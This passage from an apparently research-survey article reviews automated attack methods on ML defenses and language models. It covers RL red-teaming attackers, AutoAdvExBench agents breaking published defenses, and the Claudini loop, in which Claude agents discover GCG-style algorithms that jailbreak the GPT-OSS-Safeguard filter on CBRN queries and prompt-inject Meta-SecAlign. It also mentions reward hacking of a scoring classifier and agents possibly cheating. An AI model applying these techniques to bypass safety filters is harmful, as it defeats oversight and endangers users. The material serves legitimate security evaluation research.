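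Some of that increase may be weak evidence about defenses. Many of the printed examples are plain, undisguised requests, such as one for a fake product review, and the attacker seems to have learned partly which requests the target never refused in the first place. The same type of classifier appears to have supplied both the reward and the final score, so an attacker could score well by exploiting the classifier's mistakes instead of achieving the intended goal, which would be reward hacking. In a transfer test on the larger Gemma3-12b, the attacker trained on English prompts kept its high success rate, but the one trained on Turkish prompts became much less successful.

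*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trains a much smaller part of the attacker. Its policy only chooses a harmful request and one or more jailbreak tactics from a collection of about 50,000 requests and 13,000 tactics, and an ordinary language model then writes the attack. In each trial, a network with a few thousand weights predicts a reward, and the uncertainty of that prediction, for each of 500 random combinations. The policy draws a random score for each combination from the predicted range and picks the highest, so it sometimes tries combinations whose reward is uncertain. The evaluator's verdict on the attack is then used to update the network.

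The baseline, WildTeaming, combines the same ingredients at random. Each method had 10,000 trials per target:

| Target | Random combination (ASR, %) | Learned, more exploration (%) | Learned, less exploration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2 | 36.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8 | 15.5 | 45.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3 | 24.7 | 55.8 |

The learned choice helped most on the hardest target, where it raised the success rate fivefold. But even there, random combinations had succeeded about once in eleven trials, so the network had plenty of successes to learn from. Rewards were frequent largely because the network chose among tactics that people had already collected.

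The broadest transfer test is in *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026), which trained a policy to disguise malicious Android apps by adding pieces of code from harmless ones. At each step, the policy either adds a piece or submits the app to the detector, which returns only "malicious" or "benign". During training, the system forces a submission at least every ten steps so that the policy gets regular feedback. The attack succeeded 78.8% of the time on average across seven detectors, a relative improvement of 20.9% to 39.2% over earlier attacks with the same set of modifications.

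McFadden and colleagues also compared two ways of using a stand-in detector across 1,764 combinations of stand-in and target. They either transferred finished apps that had fooled the stand-in, or transferred the policy itself and ran it against the target. Transferring the policy gave an 82% higher success rate in relative terms. Part of this advantage may come from the policy's ability to keep modifying an app after a failed submission. The detectors ranged from linear models to deep networks and used three sets of app features, so they differed far more than the models in the MAMA tests did.

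### Transfer to an unfamiliar kind of defense

The policy in *REPLICANT* used the same list of possible modifications against every target. Adding harmless code tends to make many detectors less likely to flag an app. Breaking a new defense against adversarial images may instead require a modification or a loss that the trained attacker does not have.

All the defenses in the MAMA experiments were adversarially trained, and following the gradient works well on such models. The k-Winners-Take-All defense, however, would give a learned optimizer the same misleading gradients it gives PGD. The optimizer's hidden state can average the gradients along the attack's path, but there are at most a hundred or so of them, and Tramèr and colleagues needed 20,000 samples at every step. MAMA's penalty for departing from PGD would also hinder the optimizer against this defense.

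A stronger optimizer could do worse against the *Odds are Odd* detector, which catches PGD because PGD makes the model overconfident. An optimizer trained to push the same loss higher would also make the model overconfident, so someone still has to recognize that the loss is wrong. Training on defenses with masked gradients and detectors might help, but none of the optimizer experiments did this. There is therefore no direct evidence that a learned optimizer transfers to a new kind of defense, and there are good reasons to expect that it would not.

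The case for reuse also depends on how much computation the training saves. MAMA needs about 2,000 forward passes per image, compared with 7,400 for AutoAttack, but ODI also needs 2,000 and requires no training. Compared with ODI, training therefore saves no forward passes and improves the result by about a tenth of a percentage point. Yang and colleagues do not report how much computation the training takes. People also cannot tell why the attack works by reading the learned weights, as they can with the attack programs that later systems write.

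Reuse makes more sense for query attacks, where an attacker can train on its own models as long as it likes and then use fewer queries on every new target. The method by Du and colleagues also keeps adapting to the target, so it depends less on the target resembling the training models. For language models, Zymet and colleagues use 10,000 trials on each target, which is a lot. They report that the trained selector still beats random combination on a different model, which would let evaluators use one training run for several targets. Attackers that adapt their prompts from feedback without any training start from scratch on each target.

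## Language-model agents that write attacks on published defenses

A3 can only combine attacks that are in its library, and a learned optimizer only replaces the update rule. A language model that writes code has no fixed library, so in principle its search space contains every attack that someone could program. It could also take over work that people must do themselves when they use A3, such as getting a defense's code to run. In an early experiment, an expert directed the model step by step, but two years later researchers were testing agents that work alone.

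### GPT-4 as an expert's programmer

Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, broke AI-Guardian, a defense that had just appeared at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote all of the attack code, following his instructions.

AI-Guardian relies on three secrets. A mask $M$ selects which pixels of an image to keep, a pattern $Z$ fills in the others, and a permutation $P$ shuffles the class labels. The mask and the pattern turn an image $x$ into

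$$t(x) = M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z .$$

The defender trains one network $f$ to give the correct class $y$ for a normal image and the shuffled class $P(y)$ for an image that contains the pattern. The protected classifier adds the pattern, runs the network and undoes the shuffle:

$$g(x) = P^{-1}\big(f(t(x))\big).$$

The attacker has full access to $f$ and can query $g$ for its logits, but doesn't know the secrets. An adversarial example computed on $f$ alone should therefore fail on $g$. Carlini's attack recovers the secrets one at a time:

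1. To find the mask, query $g$ with an all-black image and then with images in which a single pixel is lit. If lighting a pixel leaves the logits exactly the same, the mask discards that pixel. For the 28-by-28-pixel digits of MNIST, this takes 785 queries.
2. To find the permutation, look for class changes that are suspiciously easy. Suppose the shuffle turns 3 into 7. The network has learned to answer "7" for a 3 with the pattern in it, so a modest change to a 3 should be enough to get a 7. For every pair of classes, the attack spends ten gradient steps on $f$ looking for a single perturbation that turns images of one class into the other. The easiest target for each class is its shuffled label.
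3. To find the pattern, simulate the defense with a guess $Z'$ and improve the guess by gradient descent until the simulated answers match the real ones:

$$\min_{Z'}\; \mathbb{E}_x \Big\| g(x) - P^{-1}\big(f(M\cdot x + (1-M)\cdot Z')\big) \Big\| .$$

The last step needs about 78 query answers, which the attacker can reuse from the first step. The attacker then has a complete copy of $g$ and can run an ordinary gradient attack on it. Carlini tested each step on 100 models with random secrets and recovered the secret perfectly every time. On the official AI-Guardian models, the full attack caused 92% of images to be classified as a class the attacker chose and reduced accuracy to 0%. AI-Guardian's creators had claimed 98% robustness, and they acknowledged that the attack works.

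Carlini supplied all the ideas. He picked AI-Guardian partly because its published evaluation looked wrong. The evaluation reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when the attacker could change each pixel by twice its full range. This is impossible, because such an attacker can replace any image with any other. Carlini also decided to recover the three secrets separately. At first he tried to recover the pattern before the permutation. GPT-4's code for this ran correctly, but the idea couldn't work.

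GPT-4 did the programming, much of it well. Before Carlini had the defense's source code, the model reimplemented AI-Guardian from his description. It wrote each piece of code in under a minute, and the mask extraction worked the first time. It rarely made mistakes in routine code such as training loops, and its errors were in the more complicated algorithmic parts. In one such error, the first program in the published transcript reorders the protected classifier's outputs and also trains them towards the shuffled labels. These two steps cancel out, so the permutation has no effect on the network, which learns the ordinary label for images with the pattern. In the same prompt, Carlini had asked for an accuracy check, which would expose the error.

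Carlini compared working with GPT-4 to advising four undergraduates on an earlier attack paper. GPT-4 didn't need to read up on the standard attacks, but it repeated mistakes he had already corrected and never asked what he meant when an instruction was unclear. It also struggled with ideas that are rare in the literature. He had no doubt that he could have written the attack faster himself.

Of the expert's six stages, GPT-4 did the coding for the forward pass and the attack, while Carlini read the paper, chose the objectives and diagnosed the failures. This was a single experiment on a defense he expected to break, so we can't infer from it how often a model would succeed or what it would do without him.

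### From 612,495 papers to 51 defenses

AutoAdvExBench, the 2025 benchmark by Carlini and colleagues, takes the expert away. It gives an agent a published defense and asks for adversarial examples. To find defenses, they started with nearly every paper from the previous ten years on arXiv, a preprint server that machine learning researchers use heavily, and filtered them in stages:

| Stage | Papers left |
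|---|---|
| Start | 612,495 |
| A simple text classifier picks out adversarial machine learning | just over 10,000 |
| GPT-4o picks out possible defenses | 1,652 |
| People select diverse defenses with public code | 211 |
| People try to run the code | 46 |

The 46 papers yield 51 implementations because some papers propose several defenses and others have more than one implementation. Carlini and colleagues left out most of the dozens of adversarial training variants because an attack on one would very likely work on the others.

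Most of the 211 defenses didn't run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated libraries or missing documentation. The benchmark contains only code that experienced researchers could get running, so an agent would probably succeed less often on a randomly chosen published defense.

For comparison, the benchmark also includes 24 exercises from a self-study course that Carlini and Alexey Kurakin published in 2020. The exercises are defenses from the literature, rewritten to be as short and easy to analyze as possible. Carlini and colleagues call them CTF-like, after the capture-the-flag puzzles that security professionals use for practice. *AIRTBench* (2025) tests agents only on puzzles of this sort. The agent attacks an AI system built for the purpose and submits a flag if it succeeds. People have solved such puzzles too, so agents can be compared directly with humans.

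In AutoAdvExBench, an agent can receive the paper, the source code, a working forward pass, a perturbation bound and 1,000 images. It has to return 1,000 changed images within the bound, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It may use any method, with no limit on time or computation. The grader runs the defense on the returned images and measures robust accuracy, so an agent earns credit only if its attack works.

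A defense counts as broken if its robust accuracy is below half of its clean accuracy. This makes successes easy to count, but it also means that no known attack can get a perfect score, because the 51 defenses include adversarially trained models that are partly robust. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack. Half of 87.3% is 43.65%, so even AutoAttack would narrowly fail to break it. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the robust accuracy of every defense instead of relying on the count, and their preprint includes such a plot. It gives no score for AutoAttack or a human expert on the same code, though, so we don't know how high a good attacker could score.

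### An agent with four subtasks

Carlini and colleagues gave GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet the paper and source code for each defense and asked for an attack program. None of the models broke any defense, even with eight attempts. When the models were given their program's output and could revise the code up to 30 times, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke three defenses, o1 broke two and GPT-4o broke one. General-purpose programming agents did little better, even when the instructions described the failing attack as a bug to fix.

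Carlini and colleagues concluded that the models failed because an attack requires several difficult steps in a row. They built an agent that works through four subtasks in the order an expert would: write a forward pass that accepts the image as a tensor (an array of numbers), make it differentiable, run FGSM, and extend that attack to an iterative one such as PGD.

In each subtask, the model can read and write files, run any code and call a tool that checks whether the subtask is complete. After each action, it sees the result and chooses the next action. People supply the overall plan, and the model writes the code for each step and tries to fix it.

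With this agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six research defenses. Giving the agent each defense's paper as well as its code didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse. Carlini and colleagues explain that the agent usually got stuck on the code before a description of the defense could help.

### How many defenses the agents broke

In the most recent version of the paper, published at the machine learning conference ICML, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses and 79% of the exercises. An ensemble of agents broke 37% of the research defenses and 87% of the exercises. Their results also include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on research code in the March 2025 preprint.

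| Agent | Research defenses (%) | Exercises (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 37 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30 | 79 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (preprint) | 21 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13 | 75 |

The preprint gives two different counts of the research defenses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke. The text and one table report 6 of 51, while a figure caption reports 9. Both versions give the percentage as 13%, which is closer to 6 of 51 (12%) than to 9 of 51 (18%).

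The preprint's results for individual defenses show why an ensemble helps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 research defenses. The same model with extended reasoning broke fewer overall, but its successes included three defenses that no other agent broke. Together, the agents broke 14 of the 51. Combining their results is sensible for an evaluator because one working attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

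Other attempts to add reasoning were less successful. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini each broke only three research defenses. Carlini and colleagues also had o3-mini review Claude 3.5 Sonnet's work and give advice after every five actions, which lowered the success rate. They point to earlier findings that reasoning models need a differently designed agent, so these results may be due more to the agent's design than to reasoning itself.

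### Where the runs stop

The preprint also reports how many of the 51 research defenses each model got through each subtask:

| | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| FGSM | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| PGD | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Average robust accuracy (%) | 72.7 | 76.6 | 78.5 | 67.2 | 63.5 |

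Returning the images unchanged would give an average accuracy of 85.8%. The final accuracy is fully objective, but the counts for the intermediate steps involve some judgement, since people can disagree about whether a gradient is useful.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defenses, and on 20 of these it never produced a working forward pass. The most common obstacle was that the defense manipulated the image in ordinary Python code, which is hard to rewrite as tensor operations. On some randomized defenses, the agent wrote a correct forward pass but didn't recognize that it had succeeded, because its output and the original's were both random and didn't match exactly.

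Another nine attempts stopped at the second subtask, almost always because the defense contained a non-differentiable component with no obvious replacement, which is the problem BPDA is designed to address.

Nine more had gradients that were useless for FGSM. In one, the model wrapped the whole non-differentiable operation in a block and gave it a made-up gradient, the sum of the input pixels. This gives the software the gradient it requires, but that gradient doesn't point towards adversarial examples. BPDA with the identity function would have been just as easy to write.

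The last two runs stopped between FGSM and PGD, where the defense masked its gradients and the model never found the right fix. An expert would start diagnosing at this point, but few runs got that far, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how well these models diagnose a failed attack.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement over Claude 3.5 Sonnet seems to come mostly from better handling of research code rather than from better attacks. It got a forward pass working on 31 defenses, compared with 15 for the older model. Of the defenses each model got working, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 35% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 40%, though the defenses that only the newer model could run may be harder to attack.

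None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an outdated version of Google's machine learning library. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Their failures don't mean that old defenses are especially strong, since many from that period turned out to rely on masked gradients. Assuming that all 16 are among the research defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the other 35, or 31%.

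### Why the exercises are easier

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Opus 4 scored almost the same on the exercises, at 75% and 79%, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defenses in research code. The exercises alone would not have revealed this difference, and the same could be true of *AIRTBench* and other benchmarks made of puzzles.

An even odder result in the preprint is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of the 24 exercises, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18. The difference could be partly luck. For nine of the newer model's eleven failures, the preprint lists no accuracy, presumably because the run never produced usable images. Its low score may therefore reflect unfinished runs more than weak attacks.

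Carlini and colleagues see the gap between the two sets as a sign of how much harder real systems are to attack than teaching examples. In research code, the weakness may be surrounded by a thousand irrelevant lines, whereas the exercises contain only the defense. The failed forward passes and the TensorFlow 1 results support this explanation, because in both cases the agent got stuck on the software before it could test the defense.

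The success criterion probably also accounts for some of the gap. The Claude agents in the preprint reduced the accuracy of the research model Pre-Training from 88.7% on clean inputs to between 60.6% and 63.0%, but success required less than 44.4%. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, even optimizers trained specifically on what appears to be the same model only reduced its accuracy to 56.63%. The Claude agents' attacks were a few points weaker than ordinary PGD, but they failed mainly because the model is fairly robust. The exercises come from a course in breaking defenses, so they presumably include fewer models that nobody can break.

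Carlini and colleagues compare totals for two different sets of defenses, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the code. A better test would give agents each defense in two forms, the original research code and a clean rewrite.

### Contamination and simplified implementations

Researchers had already published attacks on some of the 51 defenses. A model may have seen these attacks during training and could repeat them instead of working them out. This problem, known as contamination, would inflate the model's score.

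Carlini and colleagues give two reasons for not worrying much about contamination yet. The first is that the scores are low, which limits how many successes contamination can explain, though it could still account for a good share of them. The second is more convincing. When they put the published attack paper into the model's context, the success rate didn't improve significantly. Knowing the right attack was evidently not the main difficulty for these models.

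GPT-4o, o1 and both Claude Sonnet models broke k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues had broken earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced its robust accuracy to 2.0%. The models may have remembered the published attack, but Square Attack also works well on this defense and requires no understanding of it. The agents did worse on another of the thirteen, the detector by Hu, Yu and colleagues. The published attack reduces its robust accuracy to 0%, but the best agent reduced it only to 36.4%, compared with a clean accuracy of 49.1%. If the models had seen that attack in training, it didn't help them enough to match it.

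The test with attack papers applies only to the models Carlini and colleagues ran. Most of their attempts failed because the models couldn't handle the code, and a paper about attacks helps little with that. A model that can handle the code could benefit much more from remembering an attack, so contamination will likely become a bigger problem as agents improve. Carlini and colleagues expect people to publicly break more of the benchmark's defenses, and suggest updating it with newly published defenses.

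The other caveat is that, to run so many defenses, Carlini and colleagues sometimes used simplified versions or settings that may not have been the best. They warn that a successful attack in the benchmark does not prove that the original defense is broken. Low accuracy on unattacked images suggests that a few implementations have serious problems. The DISCO implementation classifies only 8.9% of these images correctly, and the Trapdoor implementation 37.7%. To refute a particular paper, an evaluator would have to rerun the attack on that paper's original model, as Carlini did with AI-Guardian.

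### Models released since mid-2025

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published AutoAdvExBench scores for models newer than Claude Opus 4. The project's public collection of agent logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, covers only models from the preprint. The 30% and 37% figures therefore describe agents from mid-2025. Agents have since become much better at related work, such as writing software exploits.

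The closest newer evidence comes from cryptography. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tested whether models can find attacks on cryptographic schemes. Three of the people behind AutoAdvExBench also worked on it. It has 191 tasks, most of them from competitions held by NIST, the US standards agency. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos 5, broke 65% to 86% of the first-tier schemes. In the second tier, they broke only 6 to 12 schemes at full strength, though more in scaled-down versions.

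A program can check whether a practical attack on a cryptographic scheme works, just as it can for adversarial examples, and finding such an attack often takes real analysis. But a cryptographic scheme usually comes with a precise specification, while half of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's failures on machine learning defenses happened before it had a working forward pass. Newer agents would almost certainly break more than 30% of the research defenses, but we can't estimate how many more from the cryptography results.

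## Programs and agents that discover new attack algorithms

In AutoAdvExBench, an agent tries to break one particular defense. Other systems search for an attack algorithm that, like PGD, works on many models. Each candidate is a program, and the system scores it by running it on a few test problems. The earliest of these systems generated 125 billion programs at random. A recent one needed only about a hundred because a language-model agent wrote each of them after studying the earlier results.

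### Searching through random programs

Fu, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks*, built a system called AutoDA to find decision-based attacks. In this setting, the attacker sees only the label that the model returns, with no scores or gradients. Many such attacks start from an image that the model already gets wrong and walk back towards the original:

1. Start with a misclassified image $x$, such as the original $x_0$ with heavy noise added.
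2. Propose a new image $x'$, using $x$, $x_0$ and fresh random noise $n$.
3. Query the model. If it still misclassifies $x'$ and $x'$ is closer to $x_0$, replace $x$ with $x'$.
4. Increase the step size $s$ if proposals often succeed, and reduce it if they rarely do. Return to step 2 until the queries run out.

Handmade attacks of this type differ mainly in step 2, so Fu and colleagues kept everything else fixed and searched for a formula for $x'$. They defined a small language with ten operations, such as adding two vectors, multiplying a vector by a number and taking a dot product. Each program could have up to 20 operations.

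Nearly all random programs are useless, and AutoDA rejects most of them without running a classifier. Of the 125 billion programs, 45.5% ignored at least one input, and another 54.5% failed a quick test of whether $x'$ is closer to the original than $x$. The remaining 0.028%, about 35 million, attacked a very small network that only distinguishes airplanes from cars. AutoDA ran these in groups of 150 for 100 steps on a single image, then ran the best program from each group for 10,000 steps on ten images. The search took about 100 hours on an older consumer graphics card.

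The best program has ten operations, half as many as the handmade Boundary attack needs in the same language. It simplifies to

$$x' = x + \big(s^2\|n\|^2 + s\,n\cdot u\big)(x_0 - x) - s\,d\,n,$$

where $d$ is the distance from $x$ to $x_0$ and $u$ is the direction. The last term is a random step that gets smaller as the attack approaches the original, and the middle term pulls the image towards the original. With $a = s\,n\cdot u$ and $b = s^2\|n\|^2$, the new distance satisfies

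$$\|x' - x_0\|^2 = d^2\,(1 - b + b^2 - a^2).$$

The proposal is therefore closer to the original whenever $b$ is below 1. The pull makes up for the distance that the random step adds, although nobody built this property into the language. For a CIFAR-10 image and the initial step size of 0.01, $b$ is about 0.3 and each proposal is about 11% closer.

The formula also explains why the program failed the distance test on ImageNet until Fu and colleagues reduced the initial step size to 0.001. ImageNet photographs have about 90 times as many pixel values, which raises $b$ to about 27 at the old step size.

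AutoDA found its attack program using a toy model, then tested it on much larger networks, including two adversarially trained ones. With fewer than 5,000 queries, the program clearly beat three hand-designed attacks. With more, it stayed ahead of two of them but fell slightly behind the third, Sign-OPT, on the defended models and on ImageNet. These results are good evidence that an attack found on a toy model can transfer to larger ones. However, AutoDA searches for a good general attack and does not adapt to how a particular defense works.

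### Letting a language model write the programs

*L-AutoDA* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) kept the same walk but had GPT-3.5 write step 2 as ordinary Python code. The model first writes ten functions. Over 20 generations, it then combines pairs of functions and makes small changes to others, and the system keeps the best. Each function's score is the average distance from the original image after up to 8,000 queries on each of eight CIFAR-10 images. The search covers roughly 200 programs, and nobody has to design a special language for it.

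Writing $\Delta$ for $x_0 - x$ and $m$ for the larger of $\|\Delta\|$ and $\|n\|$, the final function is

$$x' = x + s\Big(\Delta + \frac{\Delta}{m}\Big) + s\Big(n + \frac{s\,n}{m}\Big).$$

On CIFAR-10, $\|n\|$ is about 55, so the two terms divided by $m$ change the step by less than 2%. Dropping them leaves $x + s\Delta + sn$, which is a small move towards the original plus noise. A function from the first generation made the same move, but the size of its noise did not depend on $s$. The main improvement over it seems to have been linking the noise to the step size.

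The table shows success rates on 1,000 images, where success means getting within a distance of 0.5 of the original.

| Attack | 2,500 queries (%) | 5,000 queries (%) | 10,000 queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 14.7 | 26.2 | 65.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.2 | 16.1 | 24.6 |
| L-AutoDA | 0.0 | 0.5 | 80.3 |

The search scored each program by its distance after 8,000 queries, so quick progress did not improve a program's score. Guo and colleagues suggest that the winning program gives up early efficiency for a better final result. An evaluator limited to 5,000 queries would find it nearly useless. Guo and colleagues did not compare it with AutoDA's program, which has its largest advantage at low query counts, so we don't know which search found the better attack.

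### The token-forcing loss and greedy coordinate gradient

The next step was to search for attacks on language models. In a white-box attack of this kind, the attacker adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to the input and tries to make the model produce a chosen target. Tokens are the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes. For a suffix $x$ and a target with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, the token-forcing loss is

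$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p\big(t_i \mid \mathcal{T}(x),\, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{T}(x)$ is the complete input, including the suffix, and $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the next target token. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target.

Researchers usually report the average loss per token. An average loss of 0.12 corresponds to a typical probability of 89% per token, or about 30% for a complete ten-token target. An average loss of 2.12 corresponds to 12% per token and less than one in a billion for the whole target.

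PGD can't minimize this loss directly because there is no such thing as a slightly different token. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the gradient only to choose which replacements to try:

1. Represent each suffix token as a row of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these rows. This estimates how the loss would change for every possible replacement at every position.
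2. For each position, keep the 256 replacements with the best estimates.
3. Pick 512 single replacements at random from these.
4. Run the model on all 512 resulting suffixes and keep the one with the lowest loss. Repeat.

Step 4 is necessary because the estimates can be badly wrong, as in this example with made-up numbers:

| Replacement | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
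| New token at position 2 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| New token at position 5 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| New token at position 7 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

GCG would change position 5, although the gradient favors position 2.

Most of the computation goes into step 4. For a seven-billion-parameter model and about 25 tokens of text, one GCG step takes about $1.8 \times 10^{14}$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so a budget of $10^{17}$ FLOPs allows about 550 steps. Researchers have proposed dozens of variants that try to use such a budget better, and an agent can build on these.

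### The Claudini loop

*Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to search for new attack algorithms. The system follows Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, runs it for a fixed budget and builds on what worked. In Claudini, the agent edits an attack algorithm, which then finds jailbreaks and prompt injections without the agent writing any itself.

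The agent starts with code for 33 published attacks, their scores and a script that evaluates a new method. The attacks include GCG, many attacks derived from it, methods that optimize continuous mixtures of tokens, and methods that use no gradients. Panfilov and colleagues removed parts that only make sense for jailbreaks, such as penalties for refusals, so that every method minimizes the same loss. Some attacks may therefore score worse here than in the setting they were designed for.

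In each round, the agent reads the earlier results and code, writes a new method as a Python class, submits it to run on a GPU and records what it learned in a log. The next round begins automatically. The researchers can intervene if the agent gets stuck or starts to cheat. They fix the budget for each attack and the length of the suffix, and they instruct the agent not to override either.

Panfilov and colleagues ran the loop in two settings:

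| | Safeguard model | Random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Model attacked during development | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Qwen-2.5-7B, then Llama-2-7B, then Gemma-7B |
| Development problems | One harmful query | Five random sequences of ten tokens |
| Suffix length | 30 tokens | 15 tokens |
| FLOPs per attack during development | $10^{15}$ | $10^{17}$ |
| Held-out tests | 40 other harmful queries | Other random sequences on five models, then prompt injection on Meta-SecAlign |

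The agent never sees the held-out problems. The finished algorithm has to find a new suffix for each one within the budget, so the tests measure the algorithm rather than any suffix it found earlier.

### Breaking a safeguard model

GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B is an open-weight OpenAI model that decides whether a message is allowed under a given safety policy. Developers can place it in front of another model as a filter. The attack tries to make it skip its reasoning and accept a harmful query. The 40 test queries concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Panfilov and colleagues ran the loop twice with Claude Opus 4.6, and the second run had no access to the first run's results.

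| Method | Loss on the development query | Loss on the 40 test queries | ASR on the test queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG (best existing method) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 47.5 |
| MAC | 0.03 | 1.02 | 40 |
| TAO | 0.01 | 1.23 | 30 |
| First run, version 53 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 75 |
| Second run, version 100 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 80 |

The existing methods did better on the one development query, which turned out to be a poor guide to the other 40.

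The two runs found quite different algorithms. Version 53 combines MAC, which averages gradients over several steps, with TAO's way of choosing candidate tokens. It also replaces two tokens at a time for the first 80% of the run and one at a time after that. Version 100 builds on GCG and changes it in two ways:

- After testing single replacements, it takes the seven best and tries them in combination: the best two together, then the best three, and so on up to all seven. It keeps whichever suffix has the lowest loss. This extends an existing variant called MC-GCG.
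- After the first 10% of the budget, it regularly replaces a few tokens of its best suffix at random and continues from there. This is iterated local search, an old technique for escaping solutions that no single change can improve. The number of random replacements falls from five to three and then to one.

For each run, Panfilov and colleagues reported the version with the highest ASR on the test queries, which tends to overstate a method's true success rate. But the best of the 33 existing methods benefits from the same kind of selection, and a lead of 13 queries out of 40 is too large for selection alone to explain. The second run's similar result also makes luck a less likely explanation.

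The discovered attacks outperform existing ones in both versions of the paper, but the size of the lead is uncertain. In the abstract on the ICML conference's website, Panfilov and colleagues give an ASR of 40% for the discovered attacks and at most 10% for existing ones, a ratio of at least four. In the latest version, both figures are much higher and the ratio is 1.7. An appendix still gives 40% for version 53, a figure apparently left over from the earlier version.

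### From random targets to prompt injection

In the other setting, the agent had to force models to produce random sequences of tokens. These targets have no meaning to exploit, so Panfilov and colleagues expected only a better optimizer to help. They moved the agent to the next model whenever progress stalled, to encourage methods that work on more than one model.

For comparison, they used Optuna, a standard automatic tuning tool, to adjust the settings of 25 existing methods, with 100 trials for each. The best tuned method, I-GCG, reached a loss of 1.41 on the development targets. Claude beat this with its sixth version, and version 82 reached 0.12. Optuna's settings also overfitted, since the loss on the five development targets kept falling while the loss on held-out targets stalled.

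The table shows the average loss on held-out random targets for Claude's two best methods and for the best existing method on each model, tuned or untuned.

| Model | Best existing method | Claude version 53 | Claude version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 (I-GCG, tuned) | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.05 (GCG, tuned) | 4.17 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 2.44 (MAC, tuned) | 3.30 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B (not used in development) | 0.27 (ADC, untuned) | 0.67 | 1.41 |
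| Llama-3-8B (not used in development) | 2.01 (I-GCG, tuned) | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Average for a single method | 2.51 (I-GCG, tuned) | 1.85 | 1.85 |

(This version 53 comes from the random-target run and is unrelated to the safeguard attack with the same number.)

Claude's methods have the best averages, but most of their lead comes from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. On Llama-2-7B, tuned GCG did better than both of them, even though the agent spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. The existing methods were tuned with Optuna only on Qwen, which may have hurt their results on the other models.

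An evaluator can also run several attacks and keep the best result. Choosing the best existing method for each model gives an average loss of 2.00, close to 1.85, but requires much more computation. Choosing the best of Claude's methods for each model gives about 1.5.

Panfilov and colleagues then used the discovered algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign, a Llama-based model trained to follow the user's instructions and ignore any in the data. The attack had to make the model output one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. On the 70-billion-parameter version, Claude's best methods succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best Optuna-tuned method succeeded on 82%. The earlier abstract gave 56% for the best existing method. On the eight-billion-parameter version, Claude's best method reached 84%.

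The agent had never worked on Meta-SecAlign or on prompt injection, so this result is the strongest evidence that it found better general optimizers. But forcing a model to output one word is much easier than making an agent carry out a harmful action, and the attacker needs the model's weights. The attacks also feed token IDs directly into the model. Some of these sequences become different tokens when converted to text and tokenized again, so they might fail for an attacker who can only submit text.

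### How version 6 became version 82

The history of version 82 shows where the improvement came from. It begins with two published techniques:

- **ADC** replaces each suffix token with an adjustable mixture of all the tokens in the vocabulary, so ordinary gradient descent works. It runs several copies from different starting points and gradually narrows each mixture to a few tokens as the model gets more of the target right.
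- **LSGM** comes from I-GCG, which is a variant of GCG. It scales down the gradients that pass through the model's normalization layers, which gives more weight to the paths that skip those layers.

The main steps on the way to version 82 were these:

| Version | Change | Best loss on development targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GCG with five techniques from other methods | 5.24 |
| 3 | A simpler combination with a single starting point | 4.15 |
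| 6 | ADC with LSGM | 0.54 after 7 rounds of tuning |
| 19 | ADC with the loss summed over the copies instead of averaged | 9.11 |
| 26 | Versions 6 and 19 combined, with a weaker form of LSGM | – |
| 82 | Version 26 after 46 rounds of tuning | 0.12 |

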